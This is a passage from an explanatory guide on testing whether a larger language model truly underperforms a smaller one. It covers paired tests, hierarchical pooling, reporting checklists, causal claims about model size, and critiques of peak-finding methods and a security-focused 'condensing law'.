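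Splitting the original exam is a poor substitute for writing new questions. The International Network suggests, as a rule of thumb, keeping 20–30% of a test's questions for the final evaluation. For the college, that would be 40 to 60 questions, which could detect only gaps of about 16 points or more. Confirming a 4.5-point gap would take about 775 new questions at the usual rate of disagreement. The first estimate of the gap is probably too high, so it would be safer to plan for a three-point gap, which would take 1,750 questions.

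If the reversal reappears on a new test, the college has good evidence that the largest model does worse than the middle one on this subject. If it disappears on a test with enough questions, the original result was probably due to chance or to the middle model having seen some of the old questions in training. A non-significant result from a small new test would not show whether the reversal was real.

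### Use evidence from other subjects

A college that has tested its models on many subjects can analyse all the results together in a hierarchical model. This kind of statistical model estimates each subject's result partly from that subject's own questions and partly from the pattern across subjects. One version is

log[p / (1 − p)] = a + s + r − b

where p is the probability that a model answers a question correctly. The model's overall ability is a, s is how much better or worse it does on this subject, r is the effect of the prompt on this model, and b is the question's difficulty. The analysis estimates how much s, r and b typically vary, so it can separate a weakness in one subject from a poor prompt or a hard set of questions.

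A simpler calculation shows what pooling does to a reversal. Suppose the largest model leads the middle one by four points on average across subjects, and its true lead varies between subjects with a standard deviation of τ = 3 points. On animal medicines, it trails by 4.5 points, with a standard error of 3.1. The pooled estimate is

w × (−4.5) + (1 − w) × 4, where w = τ² / (τ² + SE²)

Here w is about 0.48, so the pooled estimate is −0.1 points, or practically no difference. With 800 questions and the same observed gap, the standard error would be about 1.6 and the pooled estimate would be −2.7. The other subjects affect the estimate less as the college asks more questions about animal medicines.

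Pooling can also hide a real exception. If the developer left veterinary texts out of the largest model's training data, its results in history and law are a poor guide to its results on animal medicines, and pooling will pull a true reversal towards zero. The college should therefore publish the raw gap next to the pooled one. *Not All Claims are Created Equal* (2019), a guide to statistical testing in language research, advises anyone using a hierarchical model to state its structure and starting assumptions and, in most cases, to justify them.

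Those assumptions can matter a great deal. Bowyer and colleagues note that a Bayesian analysis can give the probability that one model is better than another, which a p-value cannot. Using only the 39 discordant questions, and treating every possible true split as equally likely beforehand, gives a probability of about 92% that the middle model is better. That sounds much stronger than p = 0.20, although both figures come from the same data. But larger models usually do better, so starting with no preference between the two isn't reasonable. A hierarchical model replaces that assumption with evidence from other subjects.

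The method can also handle groups of related questions. In the version Bowyer and colleagues tested, each group has its own accuracy, which varies around the model's overall accuracy by an amount estimated from the data. In their simulations, only this method gave intervals of the right width for grouped questions at every test size.

NIST, the US standards institute, applied a closely related method, generalised linear mixed models, to 22 models on GPQA Diamond and two other benchmarks. It found that in many cases the method measured uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. The method also estimates each question's difficulty and how much each source of variation contributes, which would help an evaluator decide whether to add more questions or more repeats. But the method can't make up for having only one training run per size.

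### What to report

There is no settled standard for reporting these tests. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which introduced a draft guide in 2026, describes consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge". A report of a reversal should include at least:

- the exact version of each model, its total and active parameters, whether it is a base or instruction-tuned model, the provider and any quantisation
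- the full prompt, option order, reasoning mode, length limit, decoding settings and scoring rule
- the number of questions, where they came from and how they group together
- for each pair of models, how many questions both got right, only one got right and both got wrong
- the gap with its 95% interval, the p-value, and the number of comparisons examined
- the number of misread replies, cut-off replies, refusals and "I don't know" answers from each model, and the number of faulty questions
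- the result for every prompt, format, option order and seed, including those that removed the reversal
- whether the reversal appeared again on new questions

Publishing each model's score on every question would let others repeat most of the analysis. If the questions must stay private, the evaluator can replace them with code numbers and still show which ones belong together.

| Possible explanation | Check | Result that supports it |
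|---|---|---|
| Wrong version or different settings | Compare versions and settings, then run a public benchmark | The gap closes when both models run correctly |
| Misread or cut-off replies | Read the raw replies and rescore them | The larger model gains more marks |
| Refusals or caution | Count replies that decline to answer | The larger model declines more often but makes no more errors |
| Faulty answer key | Have an expert answer without seeing the key | The gap shrinks after corrections |
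| Chance in the questions | Run a paired test, then write new questions | The lead is within the range of chance, or disappears on new questions |
| Chance in the answers | Repeat with several decoding seeds | The lead changes from run to run |
| Chance in training | Test late checkpoints, or other training runs if they exist | The order of the two models changes |
| Unsuitable prompt | Try several prompts on every question | The order changes with the prompt |
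| Preference for certain letters | Rotate the options or use text scoring | The gap depends on the order or format |
| Searching many results | Correct for every comparison, then write new questions | The reversal doesn't survive |
| Test questions in the training data | Use new, private questions | The smaller model loses its lead |
| Less knowledge in the larger model | Ask new open-ended questions in several ways | The larger model still gives more wrong answers |

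## When does a reversal justify a claim about scaling?

Suppose the veterinary college writes 1,750 new questions, retests its middle and largest models on them, and finds the middle model three points ahead. At the usual rate of disagreement, that lead is 2.8 standard errors, so the reversal is probably real. The table lists four claims the college could now make, from weakest to strongest.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
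|---|---|
| The largest model scores lower than the middle one on this subject | A paired test on enough new questions, with checked scoring |
| The gap holds across protocols | Full reruns of both models with other prompts, formats, option orders and reasoning modes |
| The extra size causes the gap | Several training runs at each size, with the same data and well-tuned settings |
| There is an optimal size, beyond which models get worse | Controlled runs at many sizes, including several beyond the peak, with a significant rise and then a significant fall |

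The college can establish the first two claims by testing the models it already has. The claims about cause and optimal size concern models that someone could train, so they need training experiments. A claim about language models in general would also need results from several model families.

### Showing that size is the cause

König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, treat questions like this as questions about cause and effect. In their terms, the effect of size is

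E[score of the larger model | recipe] − E[score of the smaller model | same recipe]

The recipe is everything the developer controls in training, including the data, and E is the average over repeated runs. A released model family usually provides one run for each of the two models being compared, and their recipes often differ.

Keeping the training recipe the same across model sizes is hard, even in a controlled experiment. The best learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters, usually falls as models grow, so using one rate for every size would put some sizes at a disadvantage. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) tried many combinations of training settings on models of 4M to 268M parameters. They couldn't reliably see loss falling with size when they tried 4 or 16 combinations per size, but with 256 they could predict it accurately.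 Small models were the hardest to tune, with 7.9% of combinations coming close to the best loss at 4M parameters, compared with 28.1% at 134M.

Careless tuning will therefore usually exaggerate the benefit of size, but it could still produce a reversal if a developer tuned the middle model thoroughly and had the budget for only one attempt at the largest.

The experimenter also has to choose whether to give every model the same text or give larger models proportionally more. A larger model could fall behind smaller ones in one case but not the other.

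Experiments on 1B-parameter models can't reveal a decline that starts at 27B, although they are cheaper to run. König and colleagues point out that only larger-scale experiments can confirm that a small-scale result carries over.

Another inexpensive approach is to pool the scores of many public models. But if the largest models in the pool are older, size will look less useful than it is. Pooling also averages over model families in which size may have different effects. *AI Cartography* (2026) found that larger models had higher general ability after adjusting for who released them and how they were deployed. But it warns against relying on one average scaling law, because the effect of size varied so much between contexts. The square of the average effect was only 1.12 times the variance between contexts. If the effects followed a normal distribution, size would lower scores in about one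 context in seven.

### The condensing law

Tan, Cui and colleagues make the strongest of the four claims in *Condensing Law of Security Information* (2026). They argue that performance on security tasks peaks at a finite model size and that increasing the size further makes performance worse.

Suppose an attacker enters a database command in a web form that asks for a customer's name. A small model may not have learned enough about normal input to recognise the attack. A large model has learned what normal input looks like, but Tan and colleagues argue that its early layers correct the odd part, much as a reader skips over a typo, which leaves later layers with less evidence of the attack.

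The idea is plausible, because larger models in the Inverse Scaling Prize were more likely to finish a familiar saying in the usual way when told to end it differently. Tan and colleagues also argue that large models neglect rare cases, but controlled training experiments have found that larger models learn rare material better.

Their formal argument uses three quantities. K is how much information the model's parameters hold about normal data. R is the share of the information about the attack that survives in the model's internal representation. ε is how often the model fails to restore the normal content. With A₁, B₁ and the other letters as constants, they prove three bounds:

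1 − ε ≤ B₁ + A₁K

R ≤ C₁ε + D₁

P(wrong security judgement) ≥ L₁ − M₁R

A model needs knowledge of normal data to repair inputs well. A model that repairs them well retains little information about the attack, so it makes more errors.

These bounds don't show that larger models lose the signal. The first bound means good repair requires knowledge, but a model could have that knowledge and still not repair the anomaly. In that case, R need not fall as K rises.

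The bound on R also assumes that the representation depends on the input only through the repaired version. In a standard language model, each layer adds to the output of earlier layers, so information about the original text can remain available after a repair.

To get a peak, Tan and colleagues define usable security information as a product:

U(N) = K(N) × R(N)

where N is the model's size. They say openly that the product is an "ansatz", an assumed form that doesn't follow from the bounds, and they present the law itself as a conjecture.

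If K rises with model size and R falls, their product U doesn't necessarily peak at an intermediate size. Suppose K is 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 across five sizes. If R falls from 1.0 to 0.2 in equal steps, U is 1.0, 1.6, 1.8, 1.6 and 1.0, and the middle size is best. If R falls only to 0.6, again in equal steps, U is 1.0, 1.8, 2.4, 2.8 and 3.0, and the largest size is best. The best size depends on how fast R falls, which the theory doesn't specify.

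The evidence for a peak in performance comes from twelve models, tested on 1,000 samples of code, network traffic, system logs and records of AI agents' actions. Scores rose with total parameters and then fell. But the models may also differ in training data, tuning and age. Even if all twelve were equally good, a model that was neither the smallest nor the largest would score highest five times out of six by chance.

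Tan and colleagues fitted one model, StarCore, separately because it was fine-tuned on data in a new format. It outperformed the others despite being smaller, and the researchers suggest the new format is the reason. If they are right, training can matter more than size on this test, which makes it harder to attribute the largest models' low scores to their size.

Their other experiment uses Pythia, a family of models of different sizes trained on the same text in the same order. This isolates the effect of size much better, but the experiment doesn't measure performance. The researchers gave the models normal web inputs and several kinds of attack, then averaged the internal representations of each group. At the two layers they examined, the distance between the normal and attack averages shrank as model size increased.

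How easily two groups can be told apart depends on the distance between them relative to the spread within each group. Halving every number in a representation halves both the distance and the spread, so the groups remain just as easy to tell apart. A shorter distance therefore doesn't by itself mean that information has been lost.

The comparison also used the same layer numbers in every model. Layer 12 is halfway through Pythia 410M but only a third of the way through the 12B model, so the two models may be at different stages of processing at that layer.

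A more direct test would be to train a simple classifier on each model's representations to detect attacks. If accuracy rose and then fell as the Pythia models got larger, that would support the law, at least for those models and attacks.

### Why a curved line doesn't prove a peak

Researchers often test for a peak by fitting a quadratic, y = a + bx + cx², and checking whether c is significantly below zero. This can find a peak where none exists. Suppose five models, each several times larger than the last, score 38, 51, 59, 60 and 61. Every increase in size helps, though less and less. With the sizes numbered 1 to 5, the best-fitting quadratic gives:

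| Size | Actual score (%) | Quadratic (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38 | 38.4 |
| 2 | 51 | 50.5 |
| 3 | 59 | 58.2 |
| 4 | 60 | 61.5 |
| 5 | 61 | 60.4 |

The scores never fall, but the fitted quadratic peaks just after the fourth size, and c is significant (p = 0.03). A quadratic can't level off and stay level, so it has to turn down to match the steep rise among the small models and the flattening that follows.

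Simonsohn (2025), in *Bending Over Backwards*, found the same problem in a study concluding that moderate AI use makes workers most creative. The downward turn among heavy users came from a steep rise among light users, and it disappeared when he excluded the light users.

In *Two-lines*, Simonsohn (2017) instead fits one straight line to the low values of x and another to the high values. The result counts as a peak only if the first line slopes significantly upward and the second significantly downward. An algorithm chooses where to split the data so as to strengthen the weaker line. The lines don't have to meet, because each only estimates the average slope on its side. After a reader found a case with about 20% false positives, Simonsohn added standard errors that allow the noise to differ between the two sides.

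Another method compares a curve with no turning point, one with exactly one and one with several. *Goldilocks vs. Robin Hood* (Ganz, 2022) reports that, in simulations, this method controlled false positives better and had more power to detect real peaks.

Most model families have too few sizes for the two-lines test. Gemma 2 has three, Qwen3 has six dense ones and Qwen2.5 has seven. The test fits two separate lines, each with a height and a slope, which uses up four observations if each model counts as one. Five sizes leave only one observation to estimate the noise, and a slope has to be nearly 13 times its standard error to be significant. With eight sizes, as in Pythia, it has to be about 2.8 times.

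Adding questions makes each score more precise but doesn't add model sizes. For a claim about the released models alone, the college can use paired tests to check whether scores rise significantly up to the middle model and fall significantly after it. If both changes are significant, that would show a peak among those models, but not that size caused it.

### Peaks in groups of models

Sorting models into size groups can also create a peak. *LLM-Metrics* (Shen, Zhao and Zhu, 2026) tested 17 models with multiple-choice questions about the titles, authors, methods and venues of 549 computer science papers. It then measured how closely each model's memory of a paper tracked the paper's citation count.

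| Size group | Models | Average correlation with citations |
|---|---|---|
| 0–4B | 6 | 0.091 |
| 4–10B | 6 | 0.106 |
| 10–30B | 2 | 0.030 |
| 30–100B | 3 | 0.095 |

Shen and colleagues suggest that mid-sized models have room for well-known papers but not for obscure ones, which makes their memory a good guide to a paper's impact. But the low score in the third group (10–30B) comes entirely from Gemma-2-27B, which scored −0.048. The group's other model, Qwen2.5-14B, scored 0.108. Without Gemma-2-27B, the group would be the best instead of the worst.

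Llama-3.2-3B has the highest correlation, 0.183, which is barely above Llama-3.3-70B's 0.180. With 549 papers, each correlation has a standard error of about 0.04.

The study doesn't measure how much a model knows, either. If a model remembered every paper perfectly, its recall wouldn't correlate with citation counts, because it would be equally good for every paper.

Within the Gemma 2 family, the share of correct answers falls from 41.8% at 2B and 41.0% at 9B to 17.7% at 27B. The questions had four or five options, so the largest model scored below the 20–25% expected from guessing, perhaps because of refusals or faulty scoring. The researchers also list the two smaller models, but not the 27B, with the suffix "it", which Google uses for instruction-tuned versions. If the 27B was a base model, that could also explain the drop.

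Shen and colleagues say their experiments can't isolate the cause, and they don't treat the Gemma result as proof of a general ceiling. Two Qwen2.5 models, the 3B and the 32B, refused to answer more than 97% of the questions, so we can learn little about their memory from their correlations.

The optimal sizes claimed in the brevity study need similar caution, since that study also mixes model families.

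### Irregular trends and curves that can only rise

In their 2025 study, Lourie and colleagues found predictable improvement on only 39% of tasks. The other 61% include tasks on which scores fell or changed direction, but also tasks with sudden improvement, noisy improvement or no clear trend, so models didn't necessarily get worse on all of them. The researchers also plotted scores against loss on a validation text (text set aside for measuring loss) rather than model size, so the study doesn't directly show how often scores fall as models get larger.

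The trends depended on the experimental setup. On CommonsenseQA, scores rose and fell in one group's experiments but improved consistently in another's. The two groups used different model designs and prompts, and one offered fewer answer options. Changing the validation text could even reverse which of two training datasets seemed better for a task. A peak found with one setup may therefore result from that setup rather than from the subject being tested.

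Performance can be much more regular when one team controls the whole experiment. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, ran 130 training experiments with models of up to 17B parameters. For a fixed ratio of training text to parameters, they fitted

−log Q = A / C^α

where Q is accuracy, adjusted for guessing on multiple-choice tests, and C is training computation. Across twelve tests, the formula predicted the accuracy of models trained with up to 6.7 times more computation to within about two percentage points on average. This is good evidence that larger training runs usually help on tests like these.

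The fitted curve is weaker evidence that accuracy never falls, because A and α are positive and so the curve can only rise. If the true scores were the college's original 38, 51, 63, 58 and 56, the closest sequence that never falls would be 38, 51, 59, 59 and 59, which replaces the decline with a plateau and has errors of one to four points at the three largest sizes. Krajewski and colleagues' average error on TriviaQA was 2.6 points, so a small decline could go unnoticed unless someone checked whether the largest models consistently scored below the curve.

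Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, also fit a curve that can't fall as training computation increases. The curve estimates the score that only the top 2% of fine-tuned models exceed at each level of computation. One low-scoring large model hardly affects that estimate, because stronger models with similar computation determine it. Among the base models they examined, those trained with more computation often scored below those trained with less.

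In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to forecast accuracy without choosing the shape of the curve in advance. Its average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a standard S-shaped curve. The network predicts the rest of a training run from the first fifth of that run, so it could forecast a decline during training but not whether the next larger model will do worse.

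### What a confirmed reversal is good for

The college can use a confirmed reversal to choose between the models it tested, though it may not need one. On the rescored original exam, the upper limit of the 95% interval for the largest model's lead over the middle one was 1.6 points, or 3.9 after allowing for related questions. If the largest model costs several times more to run, the college can reasonably choose the middle one without proving that it is better.

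That choice applies to animal medicines, not to surgery or to the next release of either model, so the college should test both models on the subject it cares about, using the prompts its staff will use. Where it has no test results, the larger model is still the better guess, because Zhang and colleagues found that larger models kept a clear advantage on MMLU-Pro, a broad and difficult knowledge test.

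The result also can't predict how a still larger model would do, since scores on some tasks fall with size and then recover.

A confirmed reversal gives the developer reason to look for a fault in training, and comparing the two models' base versions is a good place to start. If the larger model leads as a base model but trails after instruction tuning, the problem probably arose in post-training, which is much cheaper to repeat than pretraining.
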